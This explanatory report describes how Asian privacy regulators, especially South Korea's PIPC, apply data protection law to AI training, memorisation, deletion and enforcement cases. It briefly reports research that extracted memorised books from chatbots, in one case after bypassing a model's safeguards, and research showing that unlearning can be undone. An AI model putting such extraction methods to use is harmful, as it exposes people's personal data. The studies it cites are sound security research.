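# Data protection authorities in Asia as de facto AI regulators

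## What is a data protection authority, and why do these bodies act on AI in Asia?

A data protection authority is a public body that enforces a law on the handling of personal data. It takes complaints, investigates companies and government offices, publishes advice on what the law requires and, if it has the power, punishes violations. Hong Kong has had one since 1996 and Thailand since 2022. Paulger, Mohamed and colleagues (2024) counted ten working authorities in August 2024 in *Regulatory Strategies of Data Protection Authorities in the Asia-Pacific Region*, a survey for the Future of Privacy Forum, a research group on privacy policy.

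Legislators did not set up these bodies with artificial intelligence in mind, but AI models are trained on enormous collections of text and images, much of it about people, and a chatbot takes in more personal data whenever someone confides in it. This gave privacy officials a reason to question AI companies, and in much of Asia they did so before any other regulator had the legal power to. A de facto AI regulator is a body that in practice sets and enforces rules for AI systems under a law with some other purpose. Whether Asia's privacy authorities fit this description, and whether it extends to the safety of AI as well as to privacy, depends on what their laws cover, what they can order and whom they answer to.

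### Personal data, sensitive data and lawful basis

Personal data is information about a living person who can be identified from it. The Korea Legislation Research Institute's *Personal Information Protection Act* (2023), the English text of South Korea's law, has a fairly typical definition, which covers names, resident registration numbers and pictures. It also covers information that doesn't identify anyone by itself but could easily be combined with other information to do so. How easy that is depends on the time, cost and technology required. Data in which codes replace names is still personal data.

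Sensitive data is personal data that gets extra legal protection, usually data on health, beliefs, criminal records and biometrics (body measurements, such as a face or iris scan). In Korea, handling it unlawfully carries up to five years in prison. Singapore has no such category (Koek and Curatella, 2026, *FPF at the Singapore Data Festival 2026*), so collecting a face scan there only has to pass the general tests of being reasonable and necessary.

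A company also needs a lawful basis, meaning a reason the law accepts for handling someone's data. The best known is consent, but a company may also need the data to perform a contract or have a legitimate interest in using it. Countries accept different reasons. In Japan, according to A&O Shearman's *Amendments to the Act on the Protection of Personal Information promulgated* (2026), a company can generally collect and use ordinary personal data without consent if it specifies the purpose and notifies the person. It needs consent to acquire sensitive data, pass data to a third party, send it abroad or change the purpose. Singapore requires consent by default, with exceptions that include business improvement and research.

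These differences shape any case against an AI company. If consent is the only available legal basis, a developer that trained on millions of strangers' posts is in trouble from the start, because it did not get their consent. If other bases are available, the dispute is about whether the developer's safeguards were good enough. In July 2026 the regulators of Singapore, Hong Kong, Thailand and the Philippines urged firms deploying AI to use the full range of bases and stop defaulting to consent, as Galvez (2026) reported in *Asian privacy regulators urge firms to move beyond consent-first AI compliance*.

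### The ladder of powers

An authority's mildest measure is administrative guidance, an official request or warning that carries no penalty of its own. Hong Kong's Privacy Commissioner for Personal Data (PCPD) issued such guidance on 16 March 2026 about the privacy and security risks of AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by using tools, accounts and other software (Clifford Chance, *Tech Policy Unit Horizon Scanner*, 2026). The next step up is a corrective recommendation, a formal Korean measure that asks a company to fix a practice. A corrective order is binding and requires the company to stop, change or delete something. An order to suspend the handling of data can amount to closing an online service. Financial penalties are more severe, and the most severe measure is a referral for criminal investigation.

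South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) has the full range of enforcement powers. It can also publish the violator's name and recommend that a company discipline the people responsible, including the chief executive. The company must comply with such a recommendation under the rule reproduced in Prighter's *Accusation and Recommendation for Disciplinary Action*. Refusing to hand over materials in order to hide a violation can bring two years in prison, which gives investigators leverage over companies reluctant to describe their training data.

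Korea has two kinds of financial penalty. An administrative fine punishes a particular lapse, such as failing to destroy data, and is capped at 30 or 50 million won (roughly $22,000 or $37,000). A penalty surcharge is a share of revenue. MLex's *South Korea's revised privacy rules take effect with tougher penalties* (2026) reports that since 11 September 2026 the surcharge can reach 10% of total revenue for repeat violations, breaches affecting ten million people or more, and breaches that follow a failure to obey a corrective order. Corrective orders therefore matter more, because ignoring one can increase the penalty for a later breach. Companies that have invested in protecting data can have the penalty reduced by up to 40%, Financial News (2026) reported.

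Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (the Singapore PDPC, since Thailand's body shares the initials) can direct an organisation to stop using data, destroy it or pay a financial penalty. The maximum penalty is 10%, as in Korea, but of turnover in Singapore, and only for organisations that turn over more than S$10 million there; for the rest it is S$1 million, according to PwC Legal's *Singapore Global Data Protection Law Overview*. Korea bases its surcharges on worldwide revenue, as Loeb & Loeb's *Overview of South Korea and Japan Privacy Enforcement* (2025) explains. A foreign AI company with revenue of $10 billion, $50 million of it from Singapore, would therefore face a maximum penalty of $1 billion in Korea and $5 million in Singapore.

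Japan's commission, the PPC, has never been able to fine anyone directly. Criminal penalties apply only if a company continues to violate the law after a PPC order. In July 2026 the Diet, Japan's parliament, voted to add a surcharge, which must start by 17 July 2028. It will apply only to certain violations, and only if the company received money or other consideration for the violation (or for stopping it), the company failed to exercise reasonable care, the harm is significant, and more than 1,000 people are affected. The amount will correspond to what the company received.

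Hong Kong's PCPD cannot fine either. It serves an enforcement notice, and a company that defies it can be taken to court, where the maximum fine is HK$50,000 (about $6,400) and imprisonment is possible. Courts had imposed fines of between HK$1,000 and HK$5,000, according to BCLP's *Amendments to Hong Kong Data Protection Law Regarding the PCPDs Sanctioning Powers*, an older note on reform plans. The government considered letting the PCPD impose fines tied to turnover but left this out of the 2021 amendment, according to DLA Piper's *Data Protection in Hong Kong, SAR*. A further review has proposed higher penalties.

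### Whom the authorities answer to

Some Asian authorities are independent commissions, the model most familiar from Europe. South Korea's PIPC sits under the prime minister and has ministerial rank, but the prime minister's general power to supervise agencies does not cover its investigations or complaint handling. The president's party recommends two of the nine commissioners, and other parties recommend three. The authorities in Japan, Hong Kong and the Philippines are also legally independent but have less political weight.

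Elsewhere the authority is an office inside a digital ministry or a development agency. Singapore's PDPC has been part of the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) since 2016, and Denise Wong, who became privacy commissioner in April 2026, is also an assistant chief executive of the IMDA. This arrangement gives the privacy office easy access to engineers and AI policy staff, but it also means that the people who might punish an AI company work for an agency whose job includes helping the technology industry grow.

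In Vietnam and China, the body that enforces privacy rules is a ministry or regulator whose main job is security or control of the internet. It has far more coercive power than a commission, and privacy is only one of the things it may want from an AI company.

| Jurisdiction | Body | Law | Place in government | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) | Personal Information Protection Act, 2011 | Independent commission under the prime minister | 10% of total revenue |
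| Japan | Personal Information Protection Commission (PPC) | Act on the Protection of Personal Information, 2003 | Independent commission in the Cabinet Office | No direct fine; surcharge matching the gain due by July 2028 |
| Singapore | Personal Data Protection Commission (Singapore PDPC) | Personal Data Protection Act, 2012 | Part of the IMDA, a development agency | S$1 million, or 10% of Singapore turnover if that exceeds S$10 million |
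| Hong Kong | Privacy Commissioner for Personal Data (PCPD) | Personal Data (Privacy) Ordinance, 1996 | Independent statutory office | None of its own; HK$50,000 from a court for defying a notice |
| Thailand | Personal Data Protection Committee (Thai PDPC) | Personal Data Protection Act, 2019 | Committee linked to the digital ministry | 5 million baht |
| Vietnam | Ministry of Public Security | Personal Data Protection Law, 2025 | Police ministry | 5% of yearly revenue for unlawful transfers abroad; ten times the proceeds for trading in data |
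| China | Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Personal Information Protection Law, 2021 | National internet regulator | 50 million yuan or 5% of yearly turnover |
| Philippines | National Privacy Commission | Data Privacy Act, 2012 | Independent, linked to the technology department | 5 million pesos per act |
| Indonesia | Agency planned in the law; none working in August 2024 | Personal Data Protection Law, 2022 | Planned to answer to the president | 2% of yearly revenue |
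| Malaysia | Personal Data Protection Department | Personal Data Protection Act, 2010 | Department of the digital ministry | 1 million ringgit, from a court |
| India | Data Protection Board, still forming in July 2026 | Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023 | Board that the central government appoints | 2.5 billion rupees |
| Taiwan | Personal Data Protection Commission, in preparation in 2025 | Personal Data Protection Act, 2010 | Independent commission planned | NT$15 million |

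For Thailand and the entries below it, the ceilings are those in force or enacted at the end of 2025, and later regulations may have changed them. Indonesia has since issued an implementing regulation that strengthens its law, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *International Report December 2026* (2026). Law professor Graham Greenleaf called Korea's privacy law Asia's toughest when it was new, and he argues in *Korea's PIPA* that it still is.

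### Why privacy officials turned to AI

The oldest laws in the region, those of Australia, New Zealand and Hong Kong, draw on guidelines that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted in 1980. The guidelines cover the purposes of data use, accuracy, security and people's rights over data about them, without naming any technology. The later laws also name no technology, so officials could apply them to chatbots without parliament amending them. According to IAPP's *How privacy and data protection laws apply to AI*, the Global Privacy Assembly, the worldwide meeting of data protection authorities, adopted a resolution in October 2023 that existing privacy laws apply to generative AI.

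The authorities also had staff, procedures and sanctions in place. In 2020 South Korea moved privacy work from its interior ministry and its communications and financial regulators into the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC). By March 2024 the PIPC had investigated the large language models (the systems behind chatbots) offered in the country. But the authorities' staff knew more about data breaches than about AI models. Koek and Curatella report that participants at a closed meeting of the region's regulators in July 2026 were still discussing how to hire technical people from fields such as digital forensics.

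For more than three years after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, most Asian governments that wanted to compel an AI company to do something had to use an older law. China's internet regulator issued binding rules for generative AI in 2023, but South Korea's AI framework law took effect only on 22 January 2026, and Linklaters' *Five Things to Know* (2026) dates new AI laws in Vietnam and Taiwan to the same quarter.

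Paulger and colleagues found that AI was a priority for seven of the ten authorities they studied, behind data breaches (nine) and cross-border data transfers (eight). Some of the ten publish no strategy, so the researchers inferred those authorities' priorities from their actions.

### A test for a de facto AI regulator

Seth Hays, who runs a rights consultancy in Taipei, was early to argue that the region's privacy regulators were shaping AI policy with their existing tools, while few governments had come close to a European-style AI law (*Asia's Privacy Regulators Shape AI Policy On The Ground*, 2024). Hays cited the Singapore PDPC's guidelines on personal data in AI recommendation and decision systems, the PIPC's guidance on automated decisions, the PCPD's compliance checks on 28 organisations, and work by the Australian and New Zealand regulators.

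The argument is suggestive, but "shaping policy" is a low bar, since a think tank can do it too. Under a stricter test, a de facto AI regulator would set AI rules that bind or guide more than one company, inspect AI systems or at least how organisations run them, and lead companies to do things they would not otherwise have done. A body that meets only one of these conditions is a privacy regulator with an interest in AI. Most of Hays's evidence concerns rules, and some of it, from Korea and Hong Kong, concerns inspection. Very little concerns changed conduct, which is the hardest condition to establish because a company under investigation may announce improvements it had planned anyway.

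By 2026 the PCPD had finished a third round of checks, on 60 organisations. In August the National Assembly in Seoul voted to let developers reuse lawfully collected personal data to build AI if they meet certain conditions. The PIPC would deliberate on whether they do, which is a rule-making role specific to AI. In Galvez's *Singapore's AI ambitions are reshaping role of its privacy regulator* (2026), Denise Wong said "We're not just regulatory and compliance checkers" and described staff reviewing the technical design of AI products before launch. She also insisted that the mandate had not changed and that data protection remained "very much at the core". The programme of a July 2026 conference in Singapore, IAPP's *How Asian Regulators are Shaping AI and Data Governance* (2026), described the region's regulators as moving decisively from guidance to enforcement. This is the organiser's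 promotional text, and its accuracy varies a great deal from country to country.

### What counts as a safety concern

Regulators on another panel about AI agents that week named safety as one of their shared aims, along with transparency, accountability and trust. Safety has no settled meaning in privacy law. Lori Baker, of the Dubai International Financial Centre, gave the example of a robot guard that hurts someone because it misread an image.

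As people who study AI risk use the term, a safety concern may be about what a model produces, such as a fake nude of a real person or instructions for making a weapon. It may also be about what an agent does with its tools, such as deleting records or breaking into a computer system. Or it may be about a dangerous capability, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, that a model could use if a person asked or if the system went wrong, whether or not it has done so yet.

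Hays acknowledged in a December 2024 talk that the work of privacy regulators does little about misinformation, fake intimate images, AI-driven fraud by organised crime and systemic bias, according to the summary in the Internet Governance Forum's *Privacy, Policy and Power in Asia's AI Regulations* (2024). These harms all come from AI outputs or misuse. AI agents and model capabilities are even further from privacy regulators' work, and they involve personal data to very different degrees. An agent with access to someone's mailbox handles personal data constantly, but a model's ability to break into networks need not depend on anyone's personal data, so an official with only a privacy law to work from may have no ground for asking about it.

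## How does a law about personal data get hold of an AI system?

Suppose a company offers a chatbot in Seoul, Tokyo and Singapore. It trains the model on posts scraped from public forums and blogs, and on users' conversations with an earlier version. One post names a pharmacist and wrongly states that she was convicted of theft. In one conversation, a 13-year-old writes about her parents' divorce.

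Privacy law applies to the post and the conversation because they are about identifiable people. Some uses of generative AI, however, involve no personal data, as Paulger noted in *Navigating Governance Frameworks for Generative AI Systems in the Asia-Pacific* (2024).

The company needs a lawful basis for handling the text. Purpose limitation means that it may use data only for the purpose it gave when collecting it, or a closely related one. Data minimisation means taking no more than the purpose requires. The company must also keep data accurate and secure and tell people what it does with their data (transparency). Extra rules cover children and transfers abroad, and Korea adds rights over fully automated decisions. Authorities in Italy, Japan and South Korea have used most of these rules against OpenAI, in decisions on ChatGPT that Paulger compared. The common complaints were that OpenAI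 lacked legal authority for the training, gave no notice in languages other than English, offered no way to correct data or opt out, and did not check users' ages.

| Stage | Main duty | Who bears it | What an authority could order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting the posts | Have a lawful basis; take no more than necessary | The developer | Stop scraping; delete the dataset |
| Training on conversations | Keep to the stated purpose, or get consent | The developer, and any company that supplied the conversations | Stop the training; ask users again; in Korea, delete the model |
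| Storage in the model | Protect against extraction; keep data no longer than necessary | The developer, and anyone running a copy | Fix the security gap; clean the data before the next training run |
| Output | Accuracy and security | The developer and the business offering the chatbot | Add filters; suspend the service |
| Automated decision | Explain it, review it and sometimes withdraw it (Korea) | The organisation making the decision | Answer the person's request; change the procedure |
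| Deletion request | Erase or correct the data, as far as the country's law allows | Whoever controls the data | Erase the record; block the output; in Korea, delete the model |

### Scraping the posts

In Korea the developer can rely on legitimate interests instead of consent. The PIPC took this position in a July 2024 guide on publicly available data and repeated it on 6 August 2025 in a longer guide that covers generative AI from planning to deployment. Publicly available data means anything the public can lawfully access, including blogs, Wikipedia, broadcasts and Common Crawl (a free archive of scraped web pages), according to Shin & Kim's *개인정보보호위원회, 'AI 개발서비스를 위한 공개된 개인정보 처리 안내서' 배포* (2024), a law firm's note on the first guide. Private conversations do not count, but the post about the pharmacist does, because the person concerned need not have published the data herself.

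To rely on legitimate interest, a developer must have an interest that clearly outweighs the rights of the people in the data, according to the Korea Legislation Research Institute's *Legal Frameworks for Enhancing the Lawfulness of Personal Data Processing* (2025). The developer also has to take precautions. Baker McKenzie's *South Korea Sets AI Standard* says it should leave out pages marked against scraping and remove resident registration numbers, bank account numbers and card numbers before training. It should also remove or disguise sensitive data, including alleged criminal convictions. The guide is not binding, but Baker McKenzie's lawyers expect the PIPC to measure companies against it in investigations, and they think a company that can show compliance will have a defence.

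Japan's statute requires no such weighing of interests for ordinary personal data, and a scraper that cannot notify each person can announce its purpose publicly instead. Sensitive data, however, requires consent unless the person herself, a public body, the press or another listed source has already made it public. An anonymous forum user is not on the list, so the rule protects the pharmacist better than it protects someone whose address or hobbies appear in the same thread. A scraper cannot identify sensitive data while copying, so in practice the developer has to search for it afterwards and delete it.

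Singapore exempts publicly available data from its consent requirement, and the Singapore PDPC explained how the exemption applies to AI in guidelines published on 20 July 2026. If anyone can read a page without restriction, a developer can scrape it. If the page is behind a "digital barrier", such as a paywall, a login or a bot-blocking tool, the developer has to consider why the barrier is there, whom it keeps out, how many steps it takes to get past it, and whether the same data is freely available elsewhere. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *PDPC issues Advisory Guidelines on Use of Personal Data in Generative AI* (2026) adds that a developer with a debatable case must write down its reasoning and show it to the commission on request.

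These barriers give less protection than they seem to. Under the draft that the commission released for comment in June, a large forum that anyone may join counted as publicly available even though it required sign-up, and so did a news site that allows a few free articles, according to Drew Network Asia's *PDPC update* (2026). The use must still be one that a reasonable person would consider appropriate, and the site's terms of use and the criminal law apply separately. Korean developers should respect a notice against scraping. In Singapore, people who publish personal data and do not want it scraped should put up a barrier.

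### Reusing the conversations

Training on the conversations is harder to justify, because users shared them to get answers. Korea's 2025 guide, as described by Shin & Kim, offers several routes. If the company collected the conversations for a purpose that includes training, the original lawful basis still holds. If not, the company can show that training is reasonably related to that purpose, replace names and other identifiers with codes (pseudonymisation), or find a separate legal ground. A company could plausibly argue that fixing the chatbot's mistakes is related to answering questions, but it would have more trouble making that argument for a credit-scoring model built from the same conversations. The exemption that the National Assembly passed in August 2026 will open another route.

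Under PIPC guidelines from April 2026, a developer's privacy policy must also state whether the company trains on what users type and how they can refuse, according to Asia Business Daily's *Privacy Policies to Become Simpler and More Specific in Response to AI*. This opt-out helps only people who read the policy or find the setting. The commission has since written a guide for users. Asia Business Daily's *Government Publishes 'Personal Information Protection Guide' to Address Users' Questions* cited a survey in which 89% of Korean adults worried about generative AI infringing their personal information.

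Singapore appears stricter about consent. A statement that the company may use data for "new product development" is not enough for large-scale training. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore AI-Specific Notification Requirement* (2026) explains that consent requires what the guidelines call an AI-specific notification, which lets users learn which types of data the company will use, how it will use them in training and what the model does. The commission also encourages companies to state how people can refuse or withdraw consent. Rajah & Tann's *Navigating the Collection and Use of Personal Data in Generative AI Development* (2026) reports that the commission clarified after the consultation that it requires no particular template.

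However, Singapore requires consent only where no exception applies. The business improvement exception can cover an AI system that improves a company's existing products, and the research exception can cover commercial research with some public benefit. According to KLRI's study, both may apply very broadly, though neither is available if anonymised data would be enough. A company refining its existing chatbot might therefore never have to send the notification.

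In Japan, the outcome depends on whether the company's original notice listed training AI models as a purpose. If the notice mentioned only answering users' questions, training is likely to count as a change of purpose, in which case the company has to ask users for consent.

The girl's conversation raises a separate problem in Korea, where a parent or guardian has to consent for a child under 14. Hays reported in 2024 that when the PIPC examined the language models offered there, it was concerned that they had no reliable way to keep out children below that age. An authority can prove this kind of violation by opening an account, without knowing how the model works.

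A company that sends Korean conversations to servers in another country also generally needs to give detailed notice and get consent, or have equivalent safeguards. In IAPP's *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles*, the privacy lawyer Kyoungsic Min described cross-border transfers as the quickest route to a penalty. Investigators can trace where an app sends its data, but they need the developer's records to find out what went into a training run.

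### When a company passes customer data to an outside AI service

Often one company collects the conversations and another trains the model. A shop may send its customer service transcripts to an outside chatbot for summarising, and the chatbot's provider may then keep them to improve its model. Cho Su-young, a law professor at Sookmyung Women's University, analysed this case in a report for the Korea Internet & Security Agency, a government body. Such training may be unlawful, according to the headline of 최 (2026), *업무 위탁 개인 정보, AI가 학습했다면 위법 소지...활용 범위 명확히 해야*, a news article that reported the findings on 4 December 2026.

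Korean law distinguishes between hiring a contractor to handle data and giving the data to a third party. A contractor may use the data only for the job it was hired to do. An AI provider that summarises transcripts or drafts replies for a shop is a contractor, so the shop needs no fresh consent from its customers. If the provider also trains its own model on the data, it is using the data for itself. On Cho's analysis, this can amount to giving the data to a third party, and the shop then needs either another legal ground or the consent of customers who know who will receive their data and why. Without either, the shop may be breaking the law and may face claims for damages, even if it never intended the training. The provider may also be liable.

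The provider's opt-out setting does not solve this. Users of the consumer versions of ChatGPT can switch off training, but the shop's customers cannot, because the account is not theirs. Their protection depends on which account the shop's staff used and what its contract allows. Cho advises that the contract ban the use of data for training and product improvement. The PIPC's 2025 guide similarly recommends that companies with sensitive data buy business versions that neither retain inputs nor train on them.

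A professor's analysis does not bind any court or authority, but this one follows closely from the statute's existing limits on contractors. Singapore's guidelines lead to a similar result. A model provider that handles prompts only to return answers is a "data intermediary" with a few duties, mainly to protect the data and not to keep it too long. If it collects those prompts to develop its model, all the duties in the Act apply. The business that deployed the chatbot remains primarily responsible for choosing a system that can comply.

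### Does the trained model contain personal data?

Training leaves the company with a file of numbers, known as weights or parameters, and nobody can open it and find the post about the pharmacist. During training, the software shows the model a passage, has it predict each next piece of text, and adjusts the weights a little to make the right piece more likely. Most passages change the weights only slightly. But if a passage recurs often or is distinctive enough, the model can end up reproducing it word for word when someone types the beginning, which researchers call memorisation.

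In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr, Wallace and colleagues showed that a language model can reproduce personal data from its training text. They had GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, generate a large amount of text, picked 1,800 outputs that looked like copies of training data, and confirmed that 604 were. Some of the copies contained names, phone numbers and email addresses, and some had appeared in only one training document.

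More recent experiments mostly use books, since researchers can compare the output with a known text. Cooper, Gokaslan, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models*, found that the largest models they tested had not memorised most books, but that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B could generate nearly all of the first Harry Potter novel from its first few words. *Extracting Books from Production Language Models* (Ahmed, Cooper, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial chatbots, whose makers add safeguards against this. The researchers recovered 76.8% of the same novel from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3 without bypassing any safeguards. They recovered 95.8% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after bypassing its safeguards, and 4% from GPT-4.1.

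A famous novel appears all over the web, and a remark about a pharmacist usually does not, so these percentages are a poor guide to how much of an ordinary person's data a model can repeat. A model's capacity also limits what it can memorise. Morris, Sitawarin, Guo and colleagues estimated in *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?* (2025) that models of the GPT type can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. By that estimate, a model with 8 billion parameters can store about 3.6 gigabytes, while its training text may be many terabytes. The model probably cannot repeat the accusation of theft if it appeared in one obscure thread, but it may well be able to if dozens of sites copied the post. A model can therefore contain one person's data and not another's, and no one can tell which without testing.

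Japan's PPC comes closest to a general answer. In its published questions and answers on the Act, it takes the view that learned parameters are not personal information as long as nothing links them to a particular individual. That condition makes the clearance a limited one, though developers will read it as general. The extraction experiments show why the condition matters, since a prompt that reliably produces a woman's name and phone number links the parameters to her.

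The Singapore PDPC expects companies to adopt methods of removing inaccurate data from models as those methods mature, so its advice assumes that a model can hold personal data. Korea's 2025 guide treats memorisation as a security problem. According to Asia Business Daily's *Guidelines for the Processing of Personal Information for Generative AI Development*, the guide calls on developers to minimise memorisation and identifies attacks that extract training data as a critical task. Developers who discover a serious weakness should report it to their board. Korea's definition of personal data depends partly on how easy it is to identify someone, so text that a model produces in response to an ordinary question would fall within it much more readily than text that takes a skilled attacker thousands of attempts to extract.

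### What the chatbot says and what others decide with it

Someone now asks the chatbot about the pharmacist, and it replies that she is a convicted thief. It may have memorised the post, or it may have made the claim up, as language models sometimes do. The harm to her is the same either way, but the difference matters legally because an invented claim has no source record for the company to correct. The company can only change what the chatbot says, by filtering the answer or training the model further. KLRI's study adds a related risk, that a model can infer a writer's gender or race from the text alone, even if no record of either exists.

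Under Korea's guide, companies should test a system for accuracy and privacy risks before release, filter inputs and outputs, and provide a channel for reporting harmful answers. How much a business must do depends on how it obtained the model. A business that rents access to a commercial model has to manage the risk largely through its contract. One that downloads an open-weight model, whose parameters the developer has published, should check where the training data came from and install security fixes promptly. One that builds its own model is responsible for every stage. Businesses in Singapore that use outside systems should get enough information from their suppliers to judge the safeguards, and should review them regularly if the system can act on its own.

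Korean rights over automated decisions apply when someone uses an AI system's output to make a decision about a person. Suppose a pharmacy chain feeds job applications to a chatbot and rejects whoever it ranks low. An applicant can ask the chain to explain and review the decision. She can also refuse it if it significantly affects her rights or obligations, subject to exceptions such as for some contracts. According to Hays, PIPC guidance from March 2024 gave hiring and fraud detection as examples and excluded advertising and recommendations. Japan's and Singapore's privacy statutes contain no equivalent right, although the Singapore PDPC encourages companies to be open about how such systems work.

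This right avoids the dispute about what is inside the model, since the application and the rejection are clearly about the applicant. But it leaves a large gap because it applies only when the process is completely automated. If a manager at the pharmacy chain clicks "approve" on each rejection, the chain will argue that a person made the decision, and the applicant will have to show that the manager merely rubber-stamped it. The right also applies only to the pharmacy chain, so the applicant cannot use it to make the developer fix the model.

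### Getting a person out of a model

The pharmacist now asks the company to delete the post. In Korea she has a right to erasure. In Japan she can demand deletion on certain grounds, for example that the company acquired the data unlawfully. Singapore gives her rights of access and correction but no general right to erasure, and a company can refuse access if providing it would be unreasonably burdensome.

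Even if the company immediately deletes the post from its training data, the chatbot will keep giving the same answer. The post and billions of other passages have already changed the model's weights, and no record exists of which passage caused which change. Deleting the post affects only models that the company trains afterwards. The sure way to remove its effect is to retrain the model from the beginning without it, at the full cost of the original training run.

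Machine unlearning aims to get the same result without starting over. Engineers usually train the model further to make the unwanted text less likely, then check that its other abilities have survived. The model may then refuse to answer or give a different answer, but the information is often still there. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025), Zhang and colleagues tested unlearned models after quantization, a routine step that rounds a model's weights so that it needs less memory and computing power. Models unlearned with methods designed to preserve their other abilities retained on average 21% of the knowledge meant to be removed, and 83% after quantization. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger retrained models on some of the facts they had unlearned. The models regained 88% of the accuracy they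 had before unlearning, including on facts left out of the retraining.

Hiding the claim may be enough for the pharmacist, because she mainly wants strangers to stop reading it. Her position is much weaker if the company has published the model's weights, since anyone with a copy can undo the unlearning or leave out the filter.

Regulators have adjusted their demands to what engineers can do. Song Kyung-hee, who chairs the PIPC, said in August 2026 that people will have a right to delete personal data used for AI training. Song also said that the commission will not require unlearning in every case and will put filtering and fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) first (Money Today, *Song Kyung-hee*, 2026). In Singapore, companies should remove personal data from training sets before the next run, keep track of better techniques, and use output filters in the meantime. These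 instructions are sensible but leave the existing model in place.

Deleting the model is the strongest remedy because only deletion is certain to remove the effect of the data without a new training run. It also takes away the product the company hoped to sell, as Min points out, so the company cannot pay a fine and keep what it gained. The US Federal Trade Commission has occasionally ordered deletion, and the PIPC ordered Alipay in January 2025 to destroy a scoring model built from Kakao Pay customers' data.

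An order to destroy a model is easier to justify in some cases than in others. Alipay's model had a narrow purpose and depended on data that the PIPC found unlawful from the start. A general chatbot is trained on data from millions of people, most of which the developer may have handled lawfully, and an authority would find it hard to justify destroying the chatbot over one forum post. The authority would have a stronger case if the company had trained the chatbot mainly on private conversations without any lawful basis. Even then, the order would not affect copies that outsiders had already downloaded.

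## What has South Korea's privacy commission made AI companies do?

The order to destroy Alipay's scoring model is probably the most severe measure the PIPC has taken over an automated system. In most of its other AI cases since 2024, the commission has relied on recommendations, which carry no fine, although some become binding once the company accepts them.

| Case | Conduct | Legal ground | Measure | Result |
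|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six AI services, March 2024 | Gaps in handling exposed identity numbers, notice to users and children's access | Data security, transparency, children's data | Recommended protection measures | Became the standard for later entrants |
| Kakao Pay, Apple and Alipay, January 2025 | Sent data on 40 million people abroad for scoring | Consent and notice for transfers abroad | Penalties for Kakao Pay and Apple; order to Alipay to destroy the model | Court upheld Kakao Pay's penalty in June 2026; Kakao Pay appealed |
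| DeepSeek, April 2025 | Sent prompts and device data abroad without telling users | Transfers abroad, transparency, children's data | Corrective and improvement recommendations | Transfers stopped; downloads resumed on 28 April 2025 |
| Wrtn, DeepSeek, OpenAI, Tesla Korea and Nike, September 2026 | Left privacy requests unanswered or replied in a foreign language | People's rights over their data | Improvement recommendations | Commission to keep pressing for changes |
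| Anthropic, November 2026 | Leak of data on about 100 Korean business accounts | Possible breach of the privacy act | Formal investigation | Opened on 10 November 2026 |

### Six AI services in 2024

The PIPC conducts a preliminary inspection when it sees a high risk to personal data and wants to investigate before a breach happens. The round that ended in March 2024 took about five months and covered six major AI services, including those of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek App New Downloads Suspended* (2025).

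The outcome was a set of "enhanced protection measures". Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025) describes two of them. Developers should delete pages that expose resident registration numbers, phone numbers or bank account details, and should state clearly how they process users' data when training a model. The PIPC's July 2024 guide on publicly available data contains much the same recommendations.

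It is hard to tell how much this changed at the six companies, because the measures carried no penalty and developers have their own reasons to keep identity numbers out of chatbot answers. But the review gave the commission a standard for other companies, and a year later it asked DeepSeek to meet that standard. The commission also used the procedure to review AI textbooks that adapt lessons to each pupil's learning data. It published its findings and recommendations in May 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued preliminary findings and recommendations on data protection*.

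### Kakao Pay, Apple and Alipay

Kakao Pay is a Korean payment app that people can link to an Apple account. Apple commissioned the Chinese payment company Alipay to build a non-sufficient funds (NSF) score for each customer, showing whether the customer was likely to have enough money to cover App Store purchases. Alipay needed data to build the score.

According to a PIPC (2025) press release, Kakao Pay sent Alipay information on all its users, then about 16 million people, three times between April and July 2018. The information included phone numbers, email addresses, account balances and the number of payments each person had made in the past seven days. From June 2019 to May 2024 Kakao Pay sent data every day, covering about 40 million people in all. These included Android users, and iPhone users made up less than 20% of the total. Alipay calculated the scores, kept updating its model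 with the new data and sent scores to Apple on request.

The commission found a different violation at each company:

- Kakao Pay had sent personal data abroad without consent. It received a penalty of 5.97 billion won ($4.16 million), an order to bring its transfers into line with the law and an order to publish the sanction on its website and app.
- Apple had not told users that Alipay was processing their data abroad, although its privacy policy named another payment contractor. It received a penalty of 2.4 billion won, a further fine of 2.2 million won and an order to correct the policy.
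- Alipay had built its model from data that Kakao Pay had no right to send. It received no fine, but had to destroy the model.

Kakao Pay's penalty comes to about 150 won, or ten US cents, for each person whose data it sent. Alipay lost the whole model because both the 2018 data and the daily transfers that followed were unlawful, which left no lawful earlier version to return to. None of the violations the commission listed concerned the scores' accuracy or their fairness to poorer customers.

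Kakao Pay sued, arguing that it had merely outsourced the calculation to Alipay and had sent the data in hashed form, with a fixed string of characters replacing each identifier. Under the rule on contractors, outsourcing would have required disclosure but no fresh consent. The commission had concluded that Kakao Pay gave the data to a third party. On 11 June 2026 the Seoul Administrative Court upheld the penalty and the order. According to *Customer Data Leaked from Alipay* (Sung, 2026), the judges found that users' agreement to identity checks and billing was not specific, clear consent to the transfer or the scoring. They also faulted Kakao Pay for sending data on people who did not use Apple's services.

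Kakao Pay has appealed. It also faces a police investigation under credit information law and a fine of about 13 billion won from the Financial Services Commission, more than twice the PIPC's penalty (Kang 2026, *Court Ruling Not Yet Finalized*). Companies in the industry fear that the PIPC's reading will cover a common arrangement in which a specialist firm processes raw data and gives its client only the result. Kang gives fraud detection and AI development as examples. The worry is reasonable, but given the court's point about people outside Apple's services, a fraud-detection firm that receives data only on the customers it is checking would be in a stronger position than Alipay was.

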